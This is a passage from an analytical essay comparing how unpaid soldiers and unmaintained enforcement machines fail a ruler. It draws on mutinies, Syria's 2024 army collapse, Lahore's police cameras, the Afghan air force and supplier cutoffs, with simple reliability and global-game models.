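Dwyer's *Tactical Communication* reviewed 66 mutinies and found that junior soldiers' usual tactics all served to open a dialogue with the leadership. Mutineers occupy an airport or a crossroads, take hostages, fire into the air, speak to journalists and wait for somebody important to arrive. Most don't attack anyone, as Dwyer writes in The Monkey Cage, but the threat of violence gets ministers to negotiate.

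Leaders often respond by handing over money, which is easier than dealing with the soldiers' complaints about their officers. None of the datasets appears to give the percentage of pay mutinies that end this way, but payment was the usual result in Côte d'Ivoire. In July 2000 soldiers there demanded $9,000 each and returned to barracks for $1,600, and a revolt by former rebels in June 2008 ended when the state began to pay them.

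Mutineers who want their arrears have a reason to leave the ruler in place, because they need a government that can pay them. A typical pay mutiny forces the ruler to renegotiate the budget quickly. The first people hurt are those who relied on the spending the ruler cuts to pay the soldiers, which in Ivory Coast in 2017 meant schoolchildren and villages without electricity. The ruler is in serious danger only when he can no longer cut spending or borrow, or when soldiers stop believing promises.

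In the Central African Republic, promises to mutineers did not prevent further mutinies. A one-day mutiny over back pay in May 1993 ended in an agreement, but another broke out four days after the first began. In 1996 soldiers who had mutinied in April took over the capital for four days in May. According to Africa Confidential's *Mutineers' mistake* (1996), they did not trust President Ange-Félix Patassé to honour the amnesty he had offered, and feared that he would arrest their leaders and rely on his presidential guard instead.

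A ruler can also refuse to bargain, but needs a force willing to fight the mutineers. Niger's military government had such a force in August 2026. *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (Asadu, 2026) reports that mutineers took hostages at the air base in the capital, Niamey, and exchanged fire with loyal troops for about a day. They outnumbered the presidential guard sent against them, and it was unclear who was winning until Russia's Africa Corps joined the fight on the ground and from the air. The Russians have only 200 to 300 personnel in the country. Dozens of mutineers died or were arrested.

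The soldiers in Niger seem to have been angry about jihadist attacks that had killed many of their comrades, and about poor rations and equipment. Pay was not the main issue, but the episode still bears on automation. One analyst remarked that full-scale repression is easier with a foreign force. A few hundred outsiders with aircraft took no part in the soldiers' quarrel and obeyed when much of the army would not, which is roughly what a ruler might want from armed machines.

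### Syria's long decline

Syria is the most dramatic recent case of an army collapsing when its ruler needed it, though that army had held together for years on poor pay.

When the uprising against President Bashar al-Assad began in 2011, Syrian army officers had base salaries of $400 to $800 a month and supplemented them through corruption. They let wealthier conscripts skip their service for a fee and had others work on their houses. Tens of thousands of soldiers defected over the next five years, yet the army survived. Khaddour (2016), in *Strength in Weakness*, argues that corruption helped it survive. Assad could bypass unreliable officers and give orders through relatives, members of his own Alawite minority and business partners, whose fortunes depended on his. Each division also had its own territory, with bases and military housing, which tied an officer's career and daily life to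 one place and made him less likely to defect.

The regime also spent its money selectively. It kept one class of conscripts in service for years on $60 to $100 a month, while militias took over much of the infantry fighting. A militiaman earned about $136 a month, compared with less than $81 for a regular soldier, and usually stayed near home. Russia and Iran supplied weapons, money and men.

After 2020 the front lines hardly moved, but the value of a soldier's pay kept falling. The government roughly doubled military salaries in 2021, when inflation passed 100 per cent, but the collapse of the Syrian pound soon wiped out the gain. By 2024 Farhan al-Khouli, a 23-year-old conscript at an outpost near the rebel-held city of Idlib, received 500,000 pounds a month, worth about $40. The regular soldier's wage in Khaddour's account was nearly 28 times smaller in pounds but worth twice as much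 in dollars.

*How Assad's army collapsed in Syria* (Reuters, 2024) includes an account from Khouli, a conscript in that army. Much of the army's food was stolen before it reached the troops, and he sometimes spent all his pay on food. His compulsory service should have lasted 18 months, but the army kept him indefinitely. He deserted once, and spent 52 days in prison after a patrol caught him.

Many other soldiers were missing with their officers' consent. Some paid about $100 to stay away. In other units, officers sent men home and collected their salaries. Khouli's outpost should have had nine soldiers but had three, one of whom his superiors did not trust with a gun. An Iraqi militia commander described a platoon with eight of its 30 men present. These are individual accounts, and Reuters could not establish how many soldiers the army lacked overall. But they show how an army can be weaker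 than it looks on the payroll, because the state kept paying for absent men and the officers who knew had good reason to keep quiet.

### Eleven days in 2024

On 27 November 2024, rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham attacked in the north-west. Khouli's commanding officer phoned from another post behind the lines and told him to stand and fight. Khouli switched his phone to airplane mode, put on civilian clothes, dropped his rifle and started walking. When he looked back, other soldiers were throwing away their weapons and following him.

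Aleppo, the country's second city, fell on 29 November without a major fight. Orders and threats did little to stop the desertions. After rebels overran a checkpoint in the south on 1 December, an intelligence agency close to the Assad family accused its own men of laxity and promised to punish anyone who refused to fight.

On 4 December Assad raised military salaries by 50 per cent. The New Arab's *Syrian regime increases army salaries as rebels call on Alawis to defect* (2024) reports that the decree excluded conscripts. They had among the least reason to stay. Hama fell on 5 December, and rebels entered Damascus on 8 December, four days after the decree, ending Assad's rule.

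A more generous raise probably would not have worked by then. For someone on $40 a month, 50 per cent more means an extra $20, and only if the government still exists on the next payday. McMahon and Slantchev's formula for the value of loyalty, *b* × *s*/(*s* + *T*), shows why, if it is applied to ordinary soldiers as well as generals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a raise lifts the benefit of the existing order, *b*, from 0.2 to 0.3. When the army has an even chance of winning, the value of loyalty rises from 0.10 to 0.15. When its chance is one in twenty, the value rises only from 0.010 to 0.015, a tenth as much. Raising soldiers' pay in 2022 might have done far more good than promising a raise in the last week.

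### How much of the collapse pay explains

Low pay does not easily explain the timing. Assad's soldiers had been poor throughout the war but had kept fighting. The biggest change in 2024 was in the support they received from abroad.

Iranian advisers and their militia allies ran much of the Syrian army's operational command. Many of the Iranians left in the spring after Israeli air strikes on Damascus, and the rest left as the rebels advanced. Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group allied with Assad, had moved most of its fighters and commanders home by October to fight Israel. Officers told Reuters that the army's central command no longer worked properly without the Iranians and Hezbollah. Units near Aleppo had no clear plan, and a Syrian colonel said the army could not hold territory there on its own. Russia still bombed the rebels, but the army no longer had effective ground forces to take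 advantage of the strikes.

Low pay had nevertheless already weakened the army considerably. It helps explain why so many posts were half empty, since men left to earn a living and badly paid officers sold them permission to go. Mid-ranking officers were angry too, complaining that years of hard-won victories had brought them no better pay or conditions. Soldiers also resented reports, which Reuters could not verify, that Assad's family was growing very rich.

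Low morale is harder to treat as a separate cause, because hunger and unpaid work can both lower it. But it also had causes that a raise would not have changed. Khouli resented endless service and brutal treatment, and a former logistics serviceman who had fought for Assad for years cheered the rebels on because he had cousins among them.

The most plausible explanation is that poor pay and corruption weakened Syria's army over several years, and that the departure of its allies left it unable to hide or survive the damage. Nobody appears to have measured how much each contributed. The causes are hard to separate, as they are for the African governments that lost revenue and foreign patrons together around 1990. Syria also differs from a simple case of unpaid wages because the state was still paying its soldiers, but not enough to live on.

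### Slow decay and sudden collapse

Soldiers often endure arrears or shrinking wages for years, though the final break can take a few days. Contrasting soldiers who leave in a day with machines that fail slowly therefore overstates the difference.

| Case | Soldiers' grievance | Time before they acted | Time from first revolt or attack to outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Côte d'Ivoire, December 1999 | Unpaid peacekeeping bonuses | Unclear | 1 day, ending in a coup |
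| Côte d'Ivoire, November 2014 | Arrears from 2009 to 2011 | 3 to 5 years | 1 day, ending in a promise of payment |
| Côte d'Ivoire, January 2017 | Bonuses, some dating from 2007 | Up to about 10 years | 2 days, ending in a deal |
| Côte d'Ivoire, May 2017 | Second instalment of the January deal | 1 day after the televised announcement | 4 days, ending in a new deal |
| Syria, November 2024 | Low pay, corruption, endless service | Several years | 11 days, ending in the ruler's fall |

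Four of these cases come from one country with an unusual number of former rebels in its army, so the figures do not give a typical waiting time. But they show that soldiers can wait longer than many fiscal crises last. A machine that works for a year without repairs would not last as long as those soldiers waited, though it would last much longer than the Ivorian soldiers waited in May 2017.

Human forces can also decay without outsiders noticing. Syrian units lost men one at a time, and Assad's opponents discovered how weak the units were by attacking them. An outpost with three soldiers instead of nine is much like what engineers call a hidden failure, a fault that nobody notices until the machine is needed. Afghanistan's army, which also had absent men on its payroll, collapsed in a similar way in 2021.

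Soldiers can still coordinate in a way that machines cannot, since a broken camera does not lead working ones to stop. A revolt at one base is a public signal to every other base, and it can spread through an army much faster than the grievance behind it developed. *Mutiny amid Repression* records 211 mutinies between 17 October and 31 December during the Russian revolution of 1905, nearly three a day, although pay was not the main cause. Khouli's neighbours abandoned their posts when they saw him abandon his.

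Watching what others do can also keep soldiers obedient. Good Authority's *Why Iran's conscript army didn't side with protesters* cites social pressure and fear of retribution as reasons ordinary troops stay in line, even during the 2022 protests, in which over 500 civilians reportedly died. These pressures work only while conscripts expect one another to obey, which is one reason an army can seem solid for years and then collapse within two weeks.

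Soldiers can also take their weapons and training to the other side, even when a ruler has guarded carefully against coups. McLauchlin's research, as Inkstick describes it, found that such armies can break apart when soldiers start a civil war directly, and that this can happen when the leader loses foreign support, among other times. Soldiers did this in Libya and Syria in 2011. In 2024 an American official described Syrian forces changing sides as well as deserting, but many soldiers took off their uniforms and went home, which left Assad undefended without giving the rebels another trained army.

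## How enforcement machines fail when upkeep stops

Some machines fail quickly when upkeep stops. In Lahore, Pakistan, half of the police cameras were offline six weeks after the repair contractor stopped work over missing funds. Once some money arrived, about three-quarters of the network worked again, and most of it survived another two and a half years of poor maintenance. Afghanistan lost the use of half its working Black Hawk helicopters in one month of 2021. Some of these losses come from wear, but the fastest usually come from losing something that many machines share, such as a repair crew or a software service.

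### How fast a fleet wears out

Suppose that machines break down at random, that their age makes no difference, and that nobody repairs them. If the failure rate is *r* per year, the share still working after *t* years is

exp(−*rt*).

With *r* = 0.2, a figure chosen only for illustration, 82 per cent of the machines work after one year, 67 per cent after two and 55 per cent after three. Fewer machines fail each year because fewer are left to fail. A ruler who needs a share *B* of the machines to stay above the breaking point has ln(1/*B*)/*r* years. A ruler who needs half of them has about three and a half years.

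Real machines also age. Batteries bought in the same month tend to wear out at around the same time, so a network can work well for years and then lose most of its capacity quickly. If a drone fleet has to cover the same area as drones break down, the remaining drones each fly more and wear out sooner. If each machine's failure rate rises in proportion to its workload and the total work stays the same, the fleet loses the same number of machines every year, instead of the same fraction, and has none left after 1/*r* years.

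| Years without repair | Constant failure rate | Ageing machines | Fixed total workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | Over 99% | 80% |
| 2 | 67% | 97% | 60% |
| 3 | 55% | 88% | 40% |
| 4 | 45% | 66% | 20% |
| 5 | 37% | 37% | 0% |

The column for ageing machines uses exp(−(*t*/5)⁴), one version of the Weibull curve that engineers use for parts that wear out.

If a ruler short of money can still pay for a few repairs, slowing repairs instead of stopping them may keep most machines working indefinitely. Engineers call the share of machines that work when needed *availability*. If a working machine fails *r* times a year on average and a repair takes an average of *d* years, availability eventually settles at 1/(1 + *rd*). With *r* = 0.2, it is 98 per cent when repairs take a month, 83 per cent when they take a year and 63 per cent when they take three years.

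### How part failures stop a whole system

The police can use a camera only if the camera, its power supply, the cable, the server and the software all work. If each of these five works 90 per cent of the time and they fail independently, the police get a picture only 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵), a much larger loss than any one part would cause alone.

Some systems also need a minimum number of working machines. Suppose a city is guarded by 100 drones and needs at least 50 that can fly. If each drone has a 60 per cent chance of working, the system works about 98 per cent of the time. If each has a 40 per cent chance, it works less than 3 per cent of the time. Without repairs, and with a constant failure rate of 0.2 a year, that drop from 60 to 40 per cent takes about two years. The system goes from almost always working to almost always failing in that time, even though the drones themselves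 seem to decline steadily.

Larger fleets have a sharper threshold. If the ruler has 1,000 drones and needs 500 to work, a drop from 55 to 45 per cent in each drone's chance of working cuts the chance of success from over 99.9 per cent to under 0.1 per cent. That drop takes about a year.

A year is still much longer than the few days in which an army can dissolve. Machines can fail that quickly only if they fail together, and the calculations so far assume that they fail independently. If all 1,000 drones take instructions from one server, they stop when the server does. Buying more drones protects a ruler against scattered breakdowns but not against a server failure.

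### Lahore's police cameras

The government of Punjab province opened Lahore's Safe City project in October 2016. It had about 8,000 cameras, some of which could recognise faces. The Punjab Safe Cities Authority ran the network for the police, and the Chinese company Huawei maintained it.

The trouble began in April 2019, when the provincial home department tried to take control of the authority from the police and the cabinet refused. After that the authority struggled to get its money, according to Dawn's *Half of Lahore no more on Safe City radar* (2020). Seven months into the financial year it had received only Rs200 million of a Rs1.49 billion grant. The finance department was also holding back Rs266 million meant for Huawei, which stopped maintenance on 1 December 2019.

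By 13 January 2020 about 4,000 cameras were offline, including some around the High Court and other places that terrorists had attacked. The authority's chief operating officer, Akbar Nasir Khan, confirmed that half the network was down. *4,000 Safe City Cameras offline due to lack of funds* (Sheikh, 2020) gave the same count three days later.

Wear cannot plausibly explain so large a loss. If half of a network broke down at random in six weeks, the average camera would last about two months, but this network was already three years old. Even if the losses had begun in July 2019, at the start of the financial year, the average life would be only about nine months.

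At the end of January the province released Rs664.7 million for repairs, running costs and the authority's employees, who had also gone unpaid. Ilyas (2020), in *Punjab govt releases funds to bring 4,000 PSCA cameras online*, reports the finance department's claim that the authority had never submitted a budget request. Lahore's cameras therefore went offline mainly because of a dispute over who controlled the money. But the province was also short of cash, and turned down requests for extra funds from the education, health and police departments that year.

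*Lahore's safe city scheme partially blinded by technical glitches* (Ilyas, 2020) reported that only about 2,000 cameras were out of order by 19 March, so about half of the missing cameras had come back within seven weeks of the payment. No report gives a breakdown by cause, and Khan said that his staff had repaired some of the cameras, so at least some had been faulty. But these losses were mostly either services that stopped for lack of payment or faults that a paid crew could fix quickly. The authority spent the maintenance money on cameras in sensitive places, and the formulas leave out the advantage a government gains by choosing which machines to save.

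The other 2,000 cameras stayed out of service for years. An official told Ilyas that the contractor had quadrupled its charges. The authority could not afford this, and Khan called the demand a breach of contract.

In September 2022 Dawn cited a count of 2,500 dead cameras out of 7,678. *Two years on, safe city cameras still inoperative* (Ilyas, 2022) reports a lower figure of about 2,000 out of 8,000 from Khan's successor, Kamran Khan. By Dawn's count, working cameras had fallen from about 6,000 to about 5,200 in two and a half years, or roughly 6 per cent a year, while by Kamran Khan's they had not fallen at all. Some cameras may have failed and been restored during that time, so the true rate of wear could be higher. Still, this is the best real example of slow decay, and it was much slower than the illustrative 20 per cent a year.

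The number of working cameras overstated what the network could still do. Two-thirds of the cameras worked, but the network had lost two of its main automated functions, facial recognition and traffic fines. Almost all of its 1,000 facial-recognition cameras had failed, as had 64 of the 66 electronic message boards that gave drivers traffic information. In 2022 the authority stopped issuing automated traffic fines, which had run at more than 10,000 a day, after over 30 per cent of its cameras failed, according to The Express Tribune's *Traffic e-challans set to return* (2023). Without facial recognition, police who want to pick known protesters out of a crowd need somebody to watch the screens.

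The authority looked for substitutes. It identified 137,000 places in the city where it might use privately owned cameras, and connected 51 of the 60 cameras on the ring road. Other people had paid for these cameras, so a government that can't afford repairs may be able to regain some of its lost surveillance this way.

In December 2022 Huawei agreed to repair the system at its own expense. The rupee's fall against the dollar had reportedly caused the deadlock, and Huawei accepted the contract's old rate of Rs104 to the dollar, according to The Express Tribune's *Chinese firm back on board with PSCA* (2022). This fits the argument that imported machines leave a ruler exposed to foreign currency shortages.

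Officials expected the repairs to take four months. In June 2023 they were still waiting for equipment to arrive by sea and had a new target of 6,500 working cameras by 14 August, according to The Express Tribune's *Chinese firm to repair PSCA cameras* (2023). Dawn (2023) reported that the contractor brought in cameras, batteries and screens to revive 2,000 cameras that had not worked for years. The need for new hardware suggests that wear or damage had caused much of this longer outage. The facial-recognition failure was at least partly a software problem, since the police said in June that they had fixed the software and restarted the system.

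Thousands of cameras were working again by September 2023, but in August 2025 the Lahore High Court heard that a significant number were out of order. Yasif (2025), in *LHC orders fix of Safe City cameras*, reported that other departments were damaging the network's fibre-optic cables during roadworks and repairs. Some cameras fail even when the government is paying its bills, so estimates of the damage from a fiscal crisis should exclude these ordinary losses.

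### The Afghan Air Force in 2021

Afghanistan's air force declined much faster than Lahore's cameras. The United States had paid for its aircraft, and foreign contractors did most of the repairs. At the end of 2020 Afghan mechanics did at most 40 per cent of the maintenance on most types of aircraft, according to *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023), a report by the US government's Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR). In January 2021 the American-led command training the air force estimated that without contractors, no aircraft type would remain effective in combat for more than a few months.

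Most of the contractors left in May and June. SIGAR (2021) counted 409 contracted mechanics in April and 101 in June, excluding those who worked on the Russian-made Mi-17 helicopter. The number working on Black Hawks fell from 198 to 56. The share of Black Hawks ready to fly fell from 77 per cent in April and May to 39 per cent in June. Readiness of the AC-208, a light attack plane, dropped from 93 to 63 per cent.

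Sami Sadat, a former Afghan general, later told SIGAR that 60 per cent of the Black Hawks were out of action "in a matter of months", which is close to the 61 per cent that were not ready in June. The share that were ready fell from 77 to 39 per cent in one month. That corresponds to a failure rate of about 8 a year, or 40 times the illustrative rate of 0.2.

The Taliban offensive also contributed, because it began at about the same time and brought more battle damage and more flying. SIGAR did not separate its effects from those of the missing mechanics, but the shortages made the damage harder to repair. *US Set Up Afghans for Failure*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes how crews flew the remaining aircraft harder and for longer between services as others dropped out. Every type of aircraft was flying at least 25 per cent past its recommended maintenance interval. Total flight hours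 from April to June were almost the same as in the previous three months, so the fleet came close to the fixed-workload case, in which each breakdown makes the next one more likely.

Afghan crews were better at maintaining aircraft they knew. They could do most of the maintenance on the Mi-17, which Afghanistan's military had used since the Soviet occupation, and the training command had once expected them to do all of it by 2019. Then the United States began replacing the Mi-17 with the more complex Black Hawk, which pushed the date back to at least 2030. In June 2021 the air force had filled 90 per cent of its posts for basic Black Hawk mechanics but none of the posts for more advanced ones.

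The readiness of AC-208 aircraft fell by 30 percentage points even though the Afghans had more qualified mechanics for them than they needed at every level. Part of the difficulty was finding spare parts. Contractors controlled the computer system that recorded what supplies each depot held, and Afghan officials told SIGAR that once the contractors left, they had almost no way to look this up.

The Taliban threatened the roads, so many checkpoints could receive supplies only by air. The loss of aircraft left soldiers in isolated bases without ammunition, and wounded men died because no helicopter came for them. As these bases fell, others followed, and the Taliban entered Kabul on 15 August. Pilots had flown nearly a quarter of the military's aircraft out of the country to escape. A ruler who keeps both soldiers and machines can't count on one to make up for the failure of the other, because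 soldiers who depend on aircraft may give up when the aircraft stop coming.

The loss of mechanics explains the failure of the aircraft better than the loss of revenue does. The mechanics left because the United States withdrew them, not because their pay had stopped. US officials said in July 2021 that they would keep funding the air force and advising it remotely, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Watchdog*.

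Gannon (2022) reported in *Watchdog warned of Afghan air force collapse ahead of U.S. pullout* that many soldiers elsewhere in the Afghan forces had not received their salaries for months. The United States had also cut its air strikes by 78 per cent in 2020. The aircraft therefore explain only part of the army's collapse, but they show how quickly a complex fleet can fail without its technicians. A ruler who could not pay foreign mechanics would probably lose them too.

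In *What Happened to the Afghan Air Force?*, Cunningham and Windrem, who both worked at SIGAR, reverse the usual contrast between soldiers and machines. They argue that an army can adapt, since a soldier may find weapons and ammunition on the battlefield, whereas an air force "will fall apart in weeks without constant support".

### Iraq's grounded drones

Unmanned aircraft can be just as hard to keep in the air. Iraq acquired 20 CH-4s, Chinese drones that can carry guided missiles, and first displayed them in 2015. By 2019, maintenance problems had left only one fully usable, according to Janes' *US-led coalition says only one Iraqi CH-4 UAV fully operable*. The fleet stopped flying that September and stayed grounded for years. Binnie's *Iraqi Su-25s, UAVs grounded because of lack of spares* reported that in early 2021 the fleet was still waiting for parts from China and eight of the drones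 had crashed.

Iraq's American-made ScanEagle surveillance drones did little better. They flew only two sorties in four months of 2019, partly because maintenance contracts had lapsed, and two in the first three months of 2021. Their operators blamed electromagnetic interference for the 2021 figure, while the US-led coalition blamed the drones' software version and an analogue ground control station.

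Iraq signed a new contract with the CH-4s' manufacturer in 2021 and announced the following August that the drones were returning to service, according to Binnie's *Iraq increasing airborne ISR capacity*. They flew 86 hours in February 2023. Iraq had gone without them for nearly three years, which would be a long time for a ruler who relied on armed drones to stay in power. It is unclear how far a shortage of money was to blame, since the coalition mentioned missing funds only for Iraq's Su-25 attack jets.

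### When everything stops at once

A supplier can stop many machines with a single decision. A private company, Forensic Data Analysts, supplied the software that South Africa's police used to manage firearm permits, track evidence and analyse intelligence. In late 2017 the police stopped paying because the contracts were under investigation for corruption, and a parliamentary committee told them not to resume. On 4 April 2018 the company cut off all three systems, according to *Forensic Services* (2021), a South African Police Service presentation to Parliament.

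TimesLIVE's *Criminal justice system being held 'to ransom' by allegedly unpaid service provider* (2018) reported that the police confirmed the shutdown but said it had not completely stopped their work. The committee wanted to know how one man could switch off government-owned equipment. The state regained access on 9 April, five days after losing it.

The dispute went on for years. In January 2019 a court ruled that the company owned the firearm-permit software and could stop the police from using it, and the police went back to paying monthly licence fees. In June 2020 the police stopped using the evidence-tracking system and recorded exhibits by hand. By March 2021 the backlog of DNA exhibits had passed 172,000, according to the Parliament of South Africa (2021). The missing software can explain only some of the backlog, because the laboratories also lacked protective equipment and a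 maintenance contract for their DNA machines.

In December 2020 the state's own technology agency began building a replacement by adding evidence tracking to an existing police system, and it expected to finish by April. The first phase cost about R3 million, while the company had demanded R644 million for its rights in all three systems. A government may thus be able to get round a software cut-off in a few months, if it can manage in the meantime and still has capable programmers.

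The South African police were refusing to pay, not unable to, but a supplier would have the same reason to cut off a bankrupt government. A supplier may also cut off a government for reasons other than money. In September 2025 Microsoft "ceased and disabled" cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, as its president, Brad Smith, told employees (*Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). The customer was Unit 8200, a military intelligence agency that had stored Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers, according to the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*.

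Unit 8200 may have lost little when Microsoft cut its access to cloud services, because up to 8,000 terabytes of data had already left Microsoft's data centre in the Netherlands, possibly for Amazon's, according to Ynetnews' *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says*. According to an article on the legal website Lawfare, private companies now hold "kill switches" over state surveillance. If so, those switches matter most when a government cannot find another supplier, which is likely if it has stopped paying its bills.

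Software licences can expire without anyone deciding to punish the customer. When Papua New Guinea's government ran out of money for its national data centre, software licences lapsed and old batteries were not replaced, according to the telecoms news site Capacity. Many enforcement machines need a data centre to work. Depending on the contract, a program whose licence has expired may keep running without updates, or it may stop on the expiry date on every machine that uses it.

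A power cut stops every machine on the same supply unless batteries or generators take over. Backup batteries are easy to neglect because a dead one makes no difference until the mains fails. A camera network that kept running through power cuts in its first year could therefore shut down during one in its fourth because its batteries had died. Lahore's contractor had to import batteries along with cameras, so backup power may have been part of the problem there too.

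A fault in shared software can disable equipment that is in perfect condition. In July 2025 Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, failed worldwide for about two and a half hours. Ukraine's army relied on thousands of its terminals. *Starlink back online overnight* (Protz, 2025) quotes a Starlink executive who attributed the outage to a failure in the software services that operate the core network. According to Arab News' *Ukraine says Starlink’s global outage hit its military communications*, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces wrote that the service was down along the entire front and that crews flew combat missions without video.

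Missed payments did not cause the Starlink outage, and engineers restored service the same night. But a fiscal crisis can make such a fault dangerous even without causing it. If a government has dismissed the people who understand its central server, a fault they would have fixed in an evening might last for weeks.

### Which machines fail slowly

Fixed cameras best fit the claim of gradual failure. They have few moving parts, and one failed camera does not put more strain on the rest. Technicians can maintain the most important sites first and take parts from cameras elsewhere. But a camera network fails gradually only while its servers, power and software keep running. Lahore's network lost half its cameras within weeks when the payments stopped.

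Facial recognition and automated fines fail more easily than the cameras they use. They need central software, good pictures and enough coverage to be worth running, so they can stop while most of the cameras go on filming. The police can then still record crimes and protests, but they need many more people to use the footage, which removes much of the saving in wages.

Helicopters, attack planes and large armed drones do not fit the claim at all. They need skilled mechanics and a steady supply of parts, and heavy use during an emergency wears them out just when the ruler needs them. Stripping broken machines for parts helps for a while. As South Vietnam collapsed in 1975, one of its officers took parts from several helicopters, but he used a working one to escape with as many of his men as he could.

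A ruler could treat small, cheap drones as ammunition and discard them after a few flights. Stockpile size would then matter more than repair quality, but the batteries would still age in storage, and the drones would still need operators and a working control link. Street robots have not been in use long enough to show how they would hold up after years of neglect.

Soldiers sometimes tolerate missed pay for longer than machines can run without proper maintenance. Ivorian soldiers put up with arrears for at least three years before they mutinied in 2014, while Afghanistan's Black Hawks lasted a month or two without most of their mechanics. A ruler who replaced a discontented garrison with helicopters or large drones could end up with a force that failed sooner. Replacing some of the police with simple cameras, maintained by local technicians, would be safer for the ruler.

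Late payment also affects soldiers and machines differently afterwards. Soldiers in Côte d'Ivoire who had won one payment by mutinying were quick to mutiny again. The authority's earlier failure to pay for Lahore's cameras did not make them less reliable, but the contractor raised its price.

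## Who notices when enforcement stops working

A ruler can keep benefiting from a broken machine as long as people believe it works. When a police camera fails, the technician watching its screen knows at once, the interior minister may hear months later, and the people walking beneath it may never find out. A drone stored in a depot for two years can be broken without anyone knowing, even the crew who would have to fly it.

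### Hidden failure

Engineers call a failure hidden when the people who run a machine would not notice it in normal use. Hidden failures mostly affect equipment that sits idle until something else goes wrong. Reliabilityweb, a website for maintenance engineers, gives the examples of a spare tyre and the device that stops a turbine from spinning too fast. The textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* puts weapons in the same class. Missiles spend most of their lives in storage, where some of their parts deteriorate, so an army has to check them periodically to know whether they work.

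A proper check covers the whole system. Efficient Plant's *Failure Finding* (1998) recommends testing a fire alarm by blowing smoke at the detector and seeing whether the alarm sounds. The equivalent for an armed drone would be to charge it, fly it and test its camera, weapons and radio link.

Suppose a stored drone has a failure rate of 0.2 a year, and technicians repair it as soon as a test finds it broken. The chance that it is broken is zero just after each test and rises until the next one. Over short intervals, it rises almost linearly, so the average chance is about half the peak. Tractian's *Failure Finding Interval (FFI)* recommends this shortcut for early planning.

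| Time between tests | Chance that the drone is broken just before a test | Average chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2% | 1% |
| 1 year | 18% | 9% |
| 3 years | 45% | 25% |

Tests cost money too, and some of them wear the equipment out. If each test costs *C* and a year without the drone would cost the ruler *L*, then testing every *x* years costs *C*/*x* a year, and hidden failures cost about *rxL*/2, where *r* is the failure rate. The total is lowest when

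*x* = √(2*C*/(*rL*)).

If a cash shortage makes each dollar matter four times as much to a ruler, the ruler should therefore wait twice as long between tests. But if the crisis also makes a revolt four times as likely, *L* also rises fourfold and the best interval does not change. The ruler is still tempted to cut the tests, because the treasury sees their cost every month and sees *L* only when a revolt comes.

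Even organisations with good reason to test their equipment often fail to. Efficient Plant reports that up to 40 per cent of the ways a complex industrial system can fail are hidden. Many maintenance programmes gave fewer than a third of protective devices any attention. Staff knew about another third but ignored them, and often nobody knew the rest existed. These figures describe factories in the 1990s, but a police force that cannot pay its bills is unlikely to do better.

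### Why a public sign of weakness matters

Joining a revolt is much safer if many others join too, so people have to guess what others will do as well as how strong the government is. Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026) study coups with a model of this problem, called a global game, in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*.

Let θ be the share of potential rebels who must take part for the regime to fall. If θ is zero or less, the regime falls even if nobody rebels, and if θ is above 1, it survives even if everybody does. In between, the outcome depends on how many people join. Someone who joins gains *b* if the revolt succeeds and loses *k* if it fails. If everyone knew θ exactly, people might all rebel because they expected others to, or all stay at home because they didn't, and the model could not predict which. Baker and colleagues therefore assume, as is usual in such games, that each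 person sees only a private and slightly inaccurate estimate of θ. Each person then joins if their estimate is below a cutoff.

Somebody whose estimate lies exactly at the cutoff is undecided. When the errors are tiny, this person cannot tell whether other people's estimates are higher or lower, so every turnout from nobody to everybody seems equally likely. The chance that turnout reaches θ is then 1 − θ. Being undecided means that (1 − θ)*b* = θ*k*, so the regime falls whenever

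θ ≤ *b*/(*b* + *k*).

When the gain and the penalty are equal, a regime falls if half or fewer of the potential rebels are enough to overthrow it. When the penalty is three times the gain, it falls only if a quarter or fewer are enough.

Automated enforcement can affect both sides of this inequality. Armed machines raise θ, but only if they work. Cameras mainly raise the penalty people expect, because the police could identify them later. A broken camera has the same effect as a working one until people learn that it is broken.

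Public news has an extra effect because everyone knows that others have heard it. In the fuller version of the model, people have private estimates of the regime's strength and also share a public expectation of it. Suppose that *b* equals *k* and the public expects θ to be 0.5. The regime then falls if θ is 0.5 or less. A newspaper report lowers the shared expectation to 0.4, while the true strength stays the same. If the private estimates have a typical error of 1 on the model's scale, the threshold rises to about 0.57. With an error of 1.75 it rises to 0.70, because people with poor private information rely more on the news. At this larger error, a regime with a strength of 0.6 would have survived before the report but would fall after it.

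The expectations in this example are invented, but both errors are close to what Baker and colleagues estimated from records of coups in about 130 countries between 1950 and 2021. None of the 198 coup attempts they classed as weak succeeded, compared with 71 of the 82 they classed as strong. They had no direct data on turnout, so they counted conspiracies as weak and popular coups as strong. But a plot that the police uncovered early would probably count as weak, and some people may have joined a strong coup only once it was winning. The contrast therefore exaggerates how much turnout alone affects whether a coup succeeds.

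The study also cannot show that signs of weakness provoke coups, because its model assumes that only the expected benefits determine whether anyone attempts one. For the same reason, the number of coups stayed the same when Baker and colleagues simulated a world with more reliable information. The main change was that large failed coups fell from three to about one. Baker and colleagues also acknowledge that laboratory experiments have given the theory only limited support.

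### Mutiny as a signal

When mutineers seize an airport and fire into the air, the whole country learns of it at once, and everyone knows that others have heard too. Schiel and colleagues treat such revolts as a guide to the actual state of relations between a government and its army. Foreign governments also interpret them this way, which is partly why *Military Insubordination and International Coercion* predicts that mutinies will invite pressure from abroad.

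But observers can misread a mutiny. When Yevgeny Prigozhin's Wagner mercenaries rebelled against the Russian leadership in 2023, many in the West took it as proof that Vladimir Putin was weak. The National Interest's *Weakened States Pose Problems for War Scenarios* agrees that Russia's weaknesses were severe, but warns that other large countries, including the United States and China, share some of their causes.

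Soldiers also look for signs that the state is strong. *Mutiny and nonviolence in the Arab Spring* argues that even the worst-treated troops are unlikely to defect if they believe the state can withstand a major uprising, and that they judge this partly by how other countries respond. Hiding the failures of a famous surveillance network may therefore help a ruler keep unpaid soldiers from defecting as well as deter protesters, since the soldiers may believe in the network too. If the failures come out, both groups could lose their fear at about the same time.

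### Cameras that deter after they die

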